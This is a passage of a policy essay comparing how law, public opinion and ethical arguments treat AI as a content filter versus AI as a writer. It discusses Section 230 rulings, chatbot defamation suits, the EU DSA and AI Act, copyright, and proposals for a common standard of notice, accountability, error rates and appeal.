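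The statute does not require a person to do the filtering for the site to be protected. According to *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), an overview by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lawyers used to assume that more automation made a platform safer, because the content more clearly remained the users' own. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a federal court in California found that X kept its protection when it used AI to moderate posts.

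### Answers and summaries that AI writes

At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch said that AI now generates poetry and polemics, which goes beyond "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content". GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* quotes the remark as a sign that chatbots would get no immunity. Gorsuch took the verbs from Section 230, which lists them among the functions of the software it covers. Writing a poem is plainly none of these, but a company could argue that an AI summary "digests" the pages it draws on.

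Two rulings that federal judge Richard Seeborg issued on the same day in March 2026 come close to a controlled comparison. Both suits concerned fraudulent investment ads on Facebook. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs said that Meta's AI tools had written some of the ads' text and made some of their images. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, they said that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads. Seeborg refused Meta immunity under Section 230 in *Bouck* and granted it in *Suddeth*, according to *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a blog post by Eric Goldman, a law professor who generally defends the statute. Scammers had supplied the idea in both cases, but Seeborg considered the resulting language in *Bouck* "still the creation of Meta".

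Meta also argued in *Bouck* that it had not known the ads were fraudulent, because only software had reviewed them. Judge Seeborg called this argument "confounding", because Meta had chosen to use the software. Goldman objects that Seeborg skipped the hard question of when a company knows what only its software has reviewed.

Seeborg still dismissed the *Bouck* case in June, because a federal statute bars suits of this kind under state law when they rest on false statements about securities. The plaintiffs had avoided Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped to write the false statements, but that argument brought their case under the securities statute. Another judge dismissed two similar cases in July for the same reason.

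Defamation suits over chatbots' statements have so far centered on questions other than immunity. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described as an accused embezzler. The journalist who received the answer had not believed it, and OpenAI had warned users about errors. In July 2026 Delaware Superior Court let a similar suit by the activist Robert Starbuck against Google go ahead. Starbuck lists 22 false outputs from August to October 2025, including invented criminal convictions, and says he had been complaining to Google since December 2023. *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) sets out Google's three grounds for dismissal, which did not include Section 230 immunity: that Starbuck had shown no damages, that he had not shown anyone received the statements, and that he had not shown "actual malice", meaning that Google knew the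 statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were.

The ruling does not make Google liable, because at this stage the court had only to decide whether Starbuck could conceivably win. The court also did not decide whether an AI's output can be defamatory, because Google had assumed for the motion that it can. Starbuck's evidence includes a response that Google's AI allegedly generated, according to which it had given false statements about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users. Google answers that nobody should rely on that figure if its AI invents things as often as Starbuck says.

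Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot*, written by one of Starbuck's lawyers, argues that neither rule in Section 230 could help an AI company. The first covers only information from others, and the chatbot invented the convictions itself. The second covers the removal of other people's material. The argument is strongest for claims the chatbot made up entirely and weaker for a summary that faithfully repeats a false claim from a web page, which is closer to the restaurant example.

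Google's AI Overviews, the answers it places above search results, falsely described a publisher as running subscription scams. European law shields search engines and hosts from much liability for other people's content, but a Munich court, ruling under German and European law, classed the overviews as Google's own content and denied it that shield (LG München I, 2026, judgment of May 28). PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports the court's reasons: the overviews have their own wording, they contained claims found in none of the sources, and if the law treated them as search results, the victims of invented claims would have nobody to sue.

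The third reason is probably the most important. When a search engine links to a false page, the victim can pursue the page's author, but an invented sentence has no other author to pursue. The ruling is an interim injunction from a regional court, and Google told reporters it would appeal.

Congress has not settled the question for the United States. Senator Ted Cruz blocked a bill by Senator Josh Hawley that would have denied AI companies immunity for what their systems generate (Fortune, 2025). In September 2026, Senate negotiators drafted a legal duty of care for AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The next month, a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Until Congress acts, courts decide case by case,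 and judges have become more reluctant to dismiss suits over generative AI at the outset (Munger, Tolles & Olson, 2026, *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230*).

### When a ranking is the platform's own speech

Section 230 protects platforms from lawsuits over their users' content, and the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects them from government restrictions on speech. Platforms invoke both, but since 2024 the two defences have begun to undermine each other.

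*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent the cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But a majority said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and ranks other people's posts by its own standards, much as a newspaper does when it chooses its articles. The privacy group EPIC stresses in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class of Online* that governments may still regulate such choices if they have a valid interest other than rebalancing public debate.

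The majority left open the status of feeds that respond only to how users behave. Justice Amy Coney Barrett went further in a separate opinion. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials* quotes her example of people who decide to remove posts supporting a certain candidate and build an algorithm to find them. She writes that the First Amendment protects that decision even if the algorithm does nearly all the deleting. She then asks about owners who "hand the reins to an AI tool" and tell it to remove whatever is hateful. If a language model determines what "hateful" means, perhaps no human has made an expressive choice.

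Platforms' current practice lies somewhere between Barrett's two cases. A company that gives a model a 26,000-word policy has made many choices itself. But small changes in a policy's wording can change a model's verdict on the same post, so some of the choices are the model's. A platform strengthens its Section 230 defence by showing that its software was neutral, but Barrett's doubt means it strengthens its First Amendment defence by showing that the software carried out its owners' opinions.

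Two months after *Moody*, a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, used this tension against TikTok. Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old, had died after TikTok's For You feed showed her a video of the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the court reasoned that if a curated feed is the platform's own expression, as *Moody* had held, then it is not someone else's information, and Section 230 does not cover it. The judges limited this to recommendations the user had not asked for. *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit* (2024), on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes their footnote saying that the outcome might differ if the girl had found the video by searching.

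The main objection to this reasoning is that publishers always express something by choosing what to print. Under Section 230, a platform is not treated as the publisher of others' information, so the law would protect very little if choosing information made it the platform's own. *Anderson, Algorithms, and Section 230 After NetChoice* warns of a new version of the Prodigy problem, in which a platform that curates content takes on more risk than one that does not. EPIC's *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning* agrees that the reasoning is doubtful but supports the result, because overly broad immunity leaves people without a remedy for harm that a company could have foreseen and prevented.

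Most courts that have considered the question since then have sided with the platforms. In 2025 the Fourth Circuit appeals court held in *M.P. v. Meta*, a suit over the 2015 murders at a Charleston church, that Meta was immune even though its algorithm had allegedly steered the killer towards white supremacist posts (Walker, 2026). Later that year a New York appeals court dismissed claims by the families of people killed in a racist shooting at a Buffalo supermarket. Cahill's *N.Y. Appellate Court Holds That Section 230 and First Amendment Protect Social* (2025) reports that the majority held that both Section 230 and the First Amendment protected the platforms, although *Anderson* had treated the two protections as incompatible.

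New York's highest court upheld the dismissal on November 23, 2026, by four votes to three. For Meta, Google's parent company and Reddit, the majority relied on causation, holding that the shooting was not a natural and foreseeable result of how the companies had designed their platforms (Peltz, 2026, *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*). The court did not rule that Section 230 covers their algorithms.

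Other decisions in 2026 went against the platforms. In August a federal judge in California, Edward Davila, refused to block a state law that restricts personalised feeds for children. Masnick (2026), in *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment*, quotes the judge's view that such a feed expresses nothing because it predicts what will keep people engaged and is "merely a mirror" of their interests. Masnick, who has long defended platforms, replies that a judgment about what somebody will like is itself an opinion. Both *Anderson* and this case involved TikTok's feed. The court in *Anderson* treated the feed as TikTok's own expression, so the company lost its immunity from suit. Because Davila found that the feed expresses nothing, TikTok for now lacks First Amendment protection for it.

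The same month, the Ninth Circuit ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability rather than an immunity from being sued. A company that fails to get a case dismissed must now litigate it to the end before it can appeal on this ground, and more than 3,000 suits against social media companies can proceed. Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered*, argues that early dismissal was the main benefit, because the cost of defending a case can push a small site to delete anything risky. Section 230 still protects more ordinary gatekeeping. In September, a judge used it to dismiss a suit over fraudulent apps in Google's store, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*.

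### What European filters must explain

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, gives platforms less protection from liability than Section 230 does. A host is liable for illegal content only if it knows about the content and fails to act quickly. As in the United States, a host does not lose its protection by looking for illegal content on its own initiative. In return, it must give its users explanations.

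Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a host that removes a post has to send the poster a statement of reasons. The statement must identify the rule or law the post broke and the facts behind the decision, disclose whether software made the decision, and explain how to contest it. The duty also covers demotion, so the DSA forbids most shadowbanning. There is an exception for deceptive commercial content sent in bulk, which is very like spam, and the spam filter is the one filter that nearly everybody accepts.

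The poster then has six months to complain free of charge through the platform's own system. By law, staff must supervise the decision, and the platform may not leave it to software alone. After that the poster can go to an independent settlement body or a court. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let people explain themselves or supply evidence when they appealed.

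Platforms must also describe in their terms and conditions the main criteria by which they rank content and any options users have to change them. Those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. Platforms must publish the accuracy figures for automated moderation that Trujillo and colleagues compared. Small companies are exempt from several of these duties.

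### What European AI authors must disclose

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which took effect on August 2, 2026, covers AI as an author. It places separate duties on companies that build AI systems and on organisations that use them.

A company that builds a chatbot must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious. A company whose system generates text, images, sound or video must mark the output in a form that other software can detect. Spelling correction and similar light editing are exempt. An amendment agreed in May 2026 gave companies until December 2, 2026, to add these marks to the output of systems already on the market, so all of Article 50 now applies.

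An organisation that publishes a deepfake, a realistic AI-made image, recording or video of real people, places or events, must disclose that AI made it. The duty for text is much narrower, covering only AI-generated or altered text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. No label is needed if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Novels, advertisements and most product descriptions fall outside the duty.

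A newspaper can therefore publish an AI-written report without a label if an editor checks it and the newspaper takes responsibility for it. The exception suits readers whose main worry is that nobody checked the facts, the most common complaint about factual texts in Nakano and colleagues' study. It does less for the larger number who want to know about the use of AI regardless. Since a label lowers a text's rating, publishers also have a commercial reason to use the exception, and readers cannot tell from an unlabelled article how careful the review was.

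The two European laws differ in whom they inform:

| | Filter (Digital Services Act) | AI author (AI Act, Article 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Person informed | The person whose post the platform restricts | The reader, viewer or listener |
| Information | The reason, whether software decided, and how to appeal | That AI made or altered the content |
| Right to contest a mistake | Complaint, then an independent body or court | None in Article 50 |
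| Published error rates | Required for automated moderation | Not required |
| Notable exception | Deceptive bulk commercial content | Text under human editorial responsibility |

European law thus demands considerably more of filters than of AI authors, even though the public is more uneasy about AI writing. The duties it places on filters are a response to how hard it is to see whom a filter's mistakes have harmed. They solve this problem only partly, because readers learn a feed's general criteria but never which posts it left out.

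The AI Act sets strict rules for filters used to judge people. Its list of high-risk uses includes screening job applications, assessing creditworthiness and deciding on university admission, much the same decisions that Americans in the Rutgers survey did not want AI to make. These systems will need human oversight, testing and records, but the 2026 amendment postponed these requirements until December 2027.

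The United States has no general federal equivalent of either set of duties. The Florida and Texas laws in *Moody* would have made platforms explain individual removals, as the DSA does. The Supreme Court left the lower courts to decide whether this requirement burdens the platforms' speech so heavily that it is unconstitutional.

### Copyright and the human selector

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register the copyright in a picture, listing an AI system as its only author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court in Washington held that American copyright requires a human author, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal.

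However, a human who only selects can be an author. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a rival had copied listings from a telephone company's directory. The Supreme Court held that nobody owns facts, but that choosing and arranging them can be original enough for copyright. The directory did not qualify because it listed every subscriber in alphabetical order. This was too predictable to be creative, and predictable choices also carry few bits of information.

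In 2023 the US Copyright Office reviewed *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with images from the AI generator Midjourney. It protected the text Kristina Kashtanova had written and her selection and arrangement of the words and pictures, but not the individual pictures, because they had no human author. In a 2025 report the Office added that prompts alone do not usually make someone the author of what a generator produces. Someone who asks for 64 pictures and keeps the best one would probably get no copyright in it, but someone who arranges twenty of them into a story might get copyright in the arrangement.

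By the same logic, a feed that software assembles for each user has no human author unless its designers' choices count as authorship. So copyright law treats machines that filter content the same as machines that write it. Only a person can be recognized as an author, whether for selecting or for writing.

### Liability, duties and public opinion

In American liability law, Section 230 favours filtering over writing, whether people or software do it. A platform is usually protected when its software selects content and exposed when its software writes it, which closely resembles public attitudes to AI. But the statute gives human moderators the same protection, and a platform whose employees wrote false summaries would lose its immunity just as Meta did in the first *Bouck* ruling. Section 230 is also more than two decades older than ChatGPT, and the distrust of machines that appears in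 surveys had no part in it. Article 50 does treat machines differently from people, because it requires a label that human writing does not need. The DSA also does so in a small way, by making platforms disclose when software took a decision and keep people involved in appeals.

The public's preferences match neither system. In the Reuters Institute's 2024 survey of eight countries, most people wanted companies rather than governments to set the content rules for search engines, video sites, messaging apps and social media. For generative AI, however, 50% of people in Britain wanted the government to have the greater say, and slightly more people in the United States and Germany preferred the government than preferred the companies. People may just be warier of a newer technology, but the difference is also consistent with accepting AI as a filter and resisting it as an author.

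Respondents were willing to let companies set the rules but still wanted them held responsible. Clear majorities in all eight countries said platforms should be responsible for showing false information that users post. Nearly two thirds agreed in the United States, where Section 230 generally shields platforms from such liability. Across the eight countries, 80% of people on the left and 65% on the right held this view about social networks. The question did not mention that a platform facing lawsuits over every false post would remove many true ones.

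Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, surveyed 1,800 Germans and 1,756 Americans about reasons for adjusting what AI systems produce. Accuracy and safety had the most support in both countries, while correcting bias and presenting the world as it ought to be had less, especially in Germany. Article 50, however, does not require accuracy. A publisher can comply with it and still publish a false article if it labels the article or if an editor reads it and misses the mistake, though the publisher may then be liable under ordinary defamation law.

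## Arguments for and against a stricter standard for AI writing than for AI filtering

The law and public opinion both treat AI writing differently from AI filtering in some respects, but both could be mistaken. Anyone defending a stricter standard for AI writing has to explain why replacing a person with a machine matters more in writing than in filtering. Showing that writing is riskier than filtering isn't enough, because if writing is riskier whoever does it, human writers deserve a stricter standard too.

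### Who answers for a statement

One argument for the stricter standard is that whoever states something as fact vouches for it. Others may ask for evidence and, if the claim is false, expect a retraction and trust the speaker less. On this view, an AI cannot vouch for anything because it loses nothing by being wrong. Replacing a human author with an AI therefore removes a safeguard that filtering never had, because a filter states nothing.

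Philosophers call a statement of this kind an assertion. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that a speaker can make one only if its outputs have the function of describing the world and the people it deals with can impose sanctions on it. They conclude that language models trained to be correct may meet the first requirement but not the second.

According to Williams and Bayne's *Chatting with Bots* (2024), sanction on this view has three conditions. People must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. People can track how reliable a chatbot is, and training on human ratings may make it sensitive to them. But there is little reason to think a chatbot has interests that a bad reputation could damage. Butlin and Viebahn give the example of a thermometer that responds to criticism without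 being punished, by cleaning and recalibrating itself after enough people have used a button to report wrong readings.

But Williams and Bayne point out that chatbots also defend their claims, give reasons for them and withdraw them when challenged. They compare chatbots to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today. She has some of an adult speaker's abilities, and others only in part, so they call her answer a "proto-assertion". *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) suggests that philosophers could find a broader notion of assertion that fits machines. By contrast, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, which LLMs cannot plausibly have.

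People can learn from a machine's statement whether or not it counts as an assertion. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) discusses the example of an airport loudspeaker, which raises the question of why an announcement would be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer makes the same one. Passengers find out about the gate change either way, but they trust the loudspeaker largely because an airport runs it and would have to deal with everyone it sent to the wrong gate. Similarly, we would ask a toddler's parents before relying on her story about the zoo. The argument for a stricter standard for AI writing needs only the premise that nobody faces consequences for a false statement, and whether that is true depends on who takes responsibility for the machine.

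### The person who signs and the ranking that recommends

A person can take responsibility for a statement that someone else utters. Williams and Bayne describe the philosopher Nickel's example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour and is responsible for what she says. Butlin and Viebahn accept that people can use AI to generate "proxy assertions" of their own. Williams and Bayne doubt that this covers most chatbot conversations, because no particular person takes responsibility for a given reply. They find a clearer case in a police department that uses AI to issue traffic fines and endorses all of them in advance.

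An editor who publishes an AI-drafted article under a byline is in much the same position as the police department. Readers can hold the editor responsible for every claim, so the argument from answerability does not count against the article, though it does count against a chatbot's reply to a private question if the company that runs the chatbot does not accept responsibility. Companies often decline it, for example by warning users that answers may contain errors.

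A signature is not enough by itself, though. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) distinguishes accepting responsibility for a machine's claim from having grounds for it that others can contest, and notes that doing one does not provide the other. An editor who signs 60 AI articles in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, and so is answerable for all 60 but has probably checked very few. Wikipedia's rule on presumptive removal avoids this problem because anyone who restores removed text must take responsibility for it and check it against its sources.

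The premise that a filter states nothing is also doubtful. In *"Google Told Me So!" On the Bent Testimony of Search Engine Algorithms*, Narayanan and De Cremer (2022) imagine a climate activist whose friend asks him whether climate change is real. He says nothing but hands her articles, with the ones he thinks most useful on top, and she forms her beliefs from the first few. Search engines do the same for people who rarely look past the first links, and these people naturally report the top result as something that "Google told me".

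Narayanan and De Cremer call this "bent testimony", borrowing the term from the philosopher Regina Rini. People treat a ranking as if it vouched for the top result, although nobody has settled whether it does. A search company can reply that it ranks pages by relevance, not truth. That reply is fair for a list of ten links on a disputed question. It is weaker when the page presents one result as the best answer, and it fails for labels. When Bluesky's moderators mark a post "rude", they are making a claim about the post, and someone ought to be accountable for it.

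So the argument from answerability applies to some filters, and it allows AI writing that a responsible person has checked.

### Publishing a falsehood and withholding a truth

Another defence of the stricter standard for AI writing is that doing harm is worse than allowing it. An AI author that invents a criminal conviction harms the person it names, while a filter that hides a good article only leaves readers without it.

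Many people judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* pooled 49 results from 13 articles and found an average difference of 0.45 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random rating of a harmful act would be harsher than one of a harmful omission about 62% of the time. The true average could plausibly lie between 0.14 and 0.77, and journals may have been more likely to publish positive results. Psychologists call the tendency "omission bias", a name that implies it is a mistake.

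Philosophers disagree about whether doing harm is worse than allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* begins with James Rachels's example of two men who each want a young cousin dead. One drowns his cousin in the bath. The other finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels sees no moral difference between them. Warren Quinn answers that killing needs a stronger justification than letting someone die, although the two may be equally bad when there is no good reason for either. By Quinn's reasoning, a platform needs less reason to withhold a true post than to publish a false one, but withholding true posts for no good reason may be just as bad as publishing false ones for no good reason.

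It is also unclear whether a filter merely allows harm, since removing a post is an act. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses similar cases of removing a protection. In one, a person jumps from a burning building towards a firefighter's net, and an enemy pulls the net away. In another, a man phones to stop his accountant from giving away a tenth of his income to save lives in a poor village. The enemy seems to kill, but the man seems only to let people die. Jeff McMahan explains the difference by arguing that removing a protection merely allows harm if the person who removes it also provided it, and if it either needs more from that person or has not yet begun to work.

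By this test, a platform that stops recommending a baker's posts to strangers only allows harm, because the platform provided that audience and would have to keep providing it. But suppose 500 customers follow the bakery and the platform stops showing them its posts. The baker and the customers made that connection, although the platform carries it, so hiding the posts is closer to pulling away somebody else's net. Blocking an email the recipient wanted is closer still. On this account, the spam filter is acceptable mainly because recipients want it to block messages.

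The difference between acting and not acting also depends on the default. *OMIT the Action* (2026), a test of moral judgment in AI models, uses pairs of questions about the same choice. In one pair, the first question is whether to euthanize an injured deer, and the second is whether to stop a friend who is about to do so. Doing nothing leaves the deer alive in the first case and dead in the second. The test counts a model as biased if it recommends doing nothing both times, because such a model favors inaction regardless of what happens to the deer.

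A forum can publish every post unless its software removes it, or hold every post until the software approves it. With the same software and rules, the same posts end up hidden either way. If omissions deserved a more lenient standard, the forum could lower its obligations by switching from removing posts to not approving them.

Authors can also do harm by omission, as when an AI summary of a medicine's leaflet leaves out a warning. The distinction between doing and allowing harm therefore only roughly matches the one between writing and filtering. It also applies to people as much as to machines, so it cannot explain why automating writing should be worse than automating filtering.

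### Whether filtering is unavoidable

One argument for the stricter standard is that society should be more tolerant of a practice it cannot do without. People post far more than anyone can read, so somebody has to select. If a platform receives 100 million posts a day and a reviewer needs ten seconds for each, it would need about 35,000 people working eight hours a day without a break. Publishing machine-written encyclopedia articles, however, is optional.

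The volume of content is hard to dispute, but it shows only that some filter is necessary. A chronological feed also deals with the volume, so platforms that personalise the ranking are making a choice. They also choose whether to keep the ranking secret.

The need for AI filtering may even be a reason to hold it to a stricter standard. In *Lecture I*, the philosopher Lazar (2024) counts social networks, search engines, email and AI chatbots among the "algorithmic intermediaries" through which people now deal with one another. Lazar argues that people gain too much from these systems to give them up, so we have to ask whether the power they confer can be held properly. People cannot avoid whatever sorts their messages as easily as they can avoid a bad newspaper. Lazar allows that a grave emergency might excuse unaccountable power, but says such cases should be rare. That exception would not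 seem to cover spam, which arrives every day.

Publishers can choose whether to use AI writing, but readers have much less choice about seeing it. Someone who searches the web may find an AI-written answer above the links without having asked for one. Some writers also have less choice, such as people who do not write English well enough to take part without help. AI writing also adds to the volume of text that needs filtering, so publishers of unwanted AI articles create part of the need that justifies the filters.

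### Whether mistakes can be undone

A platform can restore a post that a filter wrongly removed, but a reader who believed a false sentence may go on believing it after the correction. This seems to justify more care before publishing than before filtering.

In practice, a removed post comes back only if somebody kept a copy and knows that it is missing. A spam folder keeps the message where a recipient who looks can find it. Readers of a feed seldom know that a post has been removed, and a witness whose war footage a platform removes may have no other copy. Restoration can also come too late. Suppose a post would attract half of its readers in the first six hours, half of the remaining readers in the next six, and so on. If a platform removes the post at once and restores it to its old place a day later, the post loses 15 of every 16 readers. That loss matters far more for a call to a demonstration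 that afternoon than for a holiday photograph.

Whether an AI author's mistakes last depends on where the text appears. On Wikipedia, an editor can remove a false sentence as easily as restore a good one that was removed. A chatbot's false answer may appear only in one person's conversation, where nobody else can correct it. A missing fact can mislead a reader for as long as a false one, because the reader draws conclusions from what remains.

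Because its mistakes are easier to reverse, a filter that keeps copies, tells the people affected and restores posts quickly deserves more latitude than one that deletes posts silently. For the same reason, a published article with a visible history deserves more latitude than a private answer.

### Cheap to write and costly to check

The practical complaint about AI writing is that it shifts work from writers to readers. Suppose a person needs ten hours to write an encyclopedia article and a reviewer needs one hour to check it. One reviewer can keep up with ten writers. If AI cuts the writing to five minutes, one writer can keep twelve reviewers busy. The reviewer also used to be able to assume that the writer cared about the article, since few people would spend ten hours on one they didn't care about.

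Unlike the distinction between doing and allowing, this argument gives a reason why automation in particular matters more in writing than in filtering. Automating a filter normally reduces readers' work, while automating an author can increase it.

AI can also make checking easier. If a program can compare each claim with its source in a minute, reviewers may catch up. Some texts, such as computer-checkable proofs, take a reader almost no effort to check. But a writer can run the same program before publishing. If 1,000 people read an article and each spends a minute checking it, they spend nearly 17 hours on work that the writer could have done once. Readers can reasonably expect the writer to check the text and show the result.

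Filters also create work for senders. A small business whose invoices go to junk folders has to discover this, find out why and persuade an email provider to change it. A filter that saves each of a million recipients two seconds a day may take up many hours of a few senders' time. The time saved may still outweigh the time lost, but the senders did not agree to this.

The burden on readers justifies restricting large quantities of unchecked text, which a person can also produce by copying and pasting. arXiv's cap of two papers a month follows this reasoning, because it limits the number of papers regardless of who wrote them.

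### Power over what people consider

Critics of the asymmetry reply that it applies the more lenient standard to filtering, which they consider the more powerful role. Salt Lake Community College's *The Nature of Political Power* summarises the debate among political scientists over how to recognise power. Robert Dahl looked at decisions, and held that A has power over B if A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. In their 1962 essay "Two Faces of Power", Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that A can also win by keeping an issue from coming to a decision. Steven Lukes added in 1974 that A may shape what B wants, so that B has no complaint to raise. He called this perhaps the "most insidious" exercise of power.

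A mayor who wants to build a waste dump beside a poor district could prevail in three ways. The mayor could win a council vote, or arrange the agenda so that the council never discusses another site. Or the residents might never learn that another site was possible and see the dump as bad luck. A feed that buries every report about the other site could help the mayor in the second and third ways without writing anything, while showing residents only true posts.

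*Nondecisions and Power* (1975) argues that Bachrach and Baratz confuse issues that someone covertly suppresses with issues that drop out because of a general bias in the system. The same confusion affects complaints about feeds. A company may hide reports about the dump on purpose, or its software may rarely show them because few people click on local planning news. It would be unfair to accuse the company of censorship in the second case.

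Lazar's account suggests why the company still has a responsibility. Nobody owns older structures such as language and custom, which also favour some issues over others, and nobody can change them quickly. A ranking system reaches as many people, but a few managers can alter it in an afternoon. Once they know it hides planning news, they can decide whether to let it continue.

Lazar asks what power is for, how it is exercised and who exercises it. Good results answer only the first question. A company could filter wisely without a proper procedure, or follow a careful procedure that the people it affects never authorised. Lazar regards Meta's Oversight Board as an example of missing authorisation, because its procedures often look impeccable but its authority comes from the company's own decision. In a follow-up, *Lecture II* (2024), Lazar concludes that the present governance of online public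 debate falls short on all three questions.

Defenders of filters can answer that the measured effects of rankings on opinion are mostly small, and that an AI persuader changed people's opinions much more in a single conversation. They can add that users of a feed are free to read something else. These points reduce the worry about any one ranking, but not the worry that feeds reach far more people. Lazar's questions about who exercises power and how also apply whatever the size of the effect.

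However, the argument from power does not show that filters deserve a stricter standard than AI authors. Lazar also counts chatbots as intermediaries, because the companies that train them decide which requests they will refuse, and the models interpret the often vague principles behind those decisions. A chatbot that millions of people consult has power over what they consider, both when it withholds an answer and when it writes one.

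### Filters that nobody sees and filters that everybody shares

People can contest a decision only if they know about it. Someone who reads a false article can write to the editor, but a shadowbanned user may assume that their post was dull. Hidden filtering therefore weakens every other safeguard, including an appeals system that works perfectly for those who use it.

The one good reason for companies to keep their filtering secret is that spammers use any explanation to get past it. This justifies hiding the detection signals, but a company can tell someone that it removed their post, and under which rule, without revealing how the software recognised it. Determined spammers also learn a good deal without explanations by sending messages to their own accounts and seeing which arrive.

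When different organisations use the same systems or components, the same people can also get the same result from each of them, which *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) calls "outcome homogenization". Suppose a million acceptable posts each go to three platforms, and every platform's filter wrongly removes 2% of them. If the filters' mistakes are unrelated, about eight posts disappear from all three platforms (1,000,000 × 0.02³). If all three use the same filter, 20,000 do. Each platform would report a 2% error rate in both cases, so the published figures would not show the difference. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* warns that such repeated rejection could become systemic exclusion.

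Using different suppliers may not be enough. In the blog post *Algorithmic Monoculture*, elmerdata reports on a study of more than 350 language models by Elliot Kim and colleagues. On one benchmark, when two models both missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options, models that chose wrong answers at random would have agreed a third of the time. The result shows that models from different companies are less independent than they seem, but it doesn't measure how often two moderation filters fail on the same posts, because a filter can be wrong about a post in only one way.

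A defender of shared filters could say that they are at least consistent, while several different filters treat the same post differently for no good reason. Either arrangement is unfair to someone, but when filters differ, a person wrongly blocked by one can go elsewhere, which limits the harm of each mistake.

Kim's finding is at least as troubling for AI writing as for AI filtering. A reader who doubts one AI-written page may check it against another, and if the models behind them made the same mistake, the second page will seem to confirm the first.

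### One standard for both roles

Many of these arguments concern whether people know what the software did and can do something about it, which suggests a single standard for both roles. Whoever uses software to filter or to write for the public would have to give notice, name someone answerable, publish error rates and offer an appeal. In four familiar cases, this would mean roughly the following:

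| | Notice | Who is answerable | Error rate to publish | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | A junk folder the recipient can open | Email provider | Share of wanted mail blocked | Recipient moves the message back, sender can complain |
| Feed | Message to the poster about a removal or demotion | Platform | Share of removals and demotions that broke its own rules | Complaint that a person reviews |
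| AI-written encyclopedia article | Label on the article | Editor who publishes it | Share of claims the sources do not support | Any reader can correct the article |
| AI search answer | Label on the answer | Search company | Unsupported claims and misleading omissions | Complaint by a reader or a person it describes |

For recipients, the spam filter already comes close to meeting the standard, but senders usually don't learn that their messages were filtered. Notifying all senders would mostly help spammers, though a provider could notify those who have proved who they are.

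Feeds are harder, because there is no correct ranking to count errors against. A platform can measure how often it demoted a post that its rules allowed, but not whether a cousin's wedding should have come above a news report. It could instead publish the share of posts from followed accounts that reach their followers. It cannot usefully tell readers about every post it left out, but an option to see the unranked feed would let them judge for themselves, as the junk folder does for email.

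The encyclopedia article's error rate needs careful definition because it can be measured per claim or per article. If each of 40 claims has a 98% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the whole article is free of errors only 45% of the time. A publisher could truthfully advertise either figure. The common standard would allow an AI-written article like this if an editor checked it, so Wikipedia's ban is stricter. A practical reason for the ban is that volunteers cannot see whether an editor actually checked the article.

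The standard is hardest to meet for AI search answers. The company has to measure errors in both the choice of sources and the wording. The text may differ from one search to the next, so correcting one answer does not guarantee that the next will be right. A person described in an answer may never see it. According to Robert Starbuck, Google's AI answers still included made-up criminal convictions for him nearly two years after his first complaint. For an appeal to be of much use, the company would have to keep records of its answers and test later ones for the same false claim.

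Applying all four requirements to everyone would be excessive. A hobby forum with 200 members does not need to publish error rates for its spam filter. The requirements should be stricter when more people are affected and when each has more to lose, so a feed that traders depend on would face stricter ones than a small website with AI-written recipes. By Lazar's reasoning, even a company that met every requirement would have justified only how it uses its power, and its users would still have had no part in choosing the rules.

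### AI text that a person has checked

Suppose an editor checks every claim in an AI-written article against its source, signs the article and labels it as AI-written. The editor then has grounds to answer for the article, and readers know how it was written and do not have to check it themselves. Using AI was still unnecessary, but that is no objection to a sound article. The arguments from answerability, harm and the burden on readers therefore support resisting AI writing only when it is unreviewed, and the argument for notice supports resisting it only when it is undisclosed.

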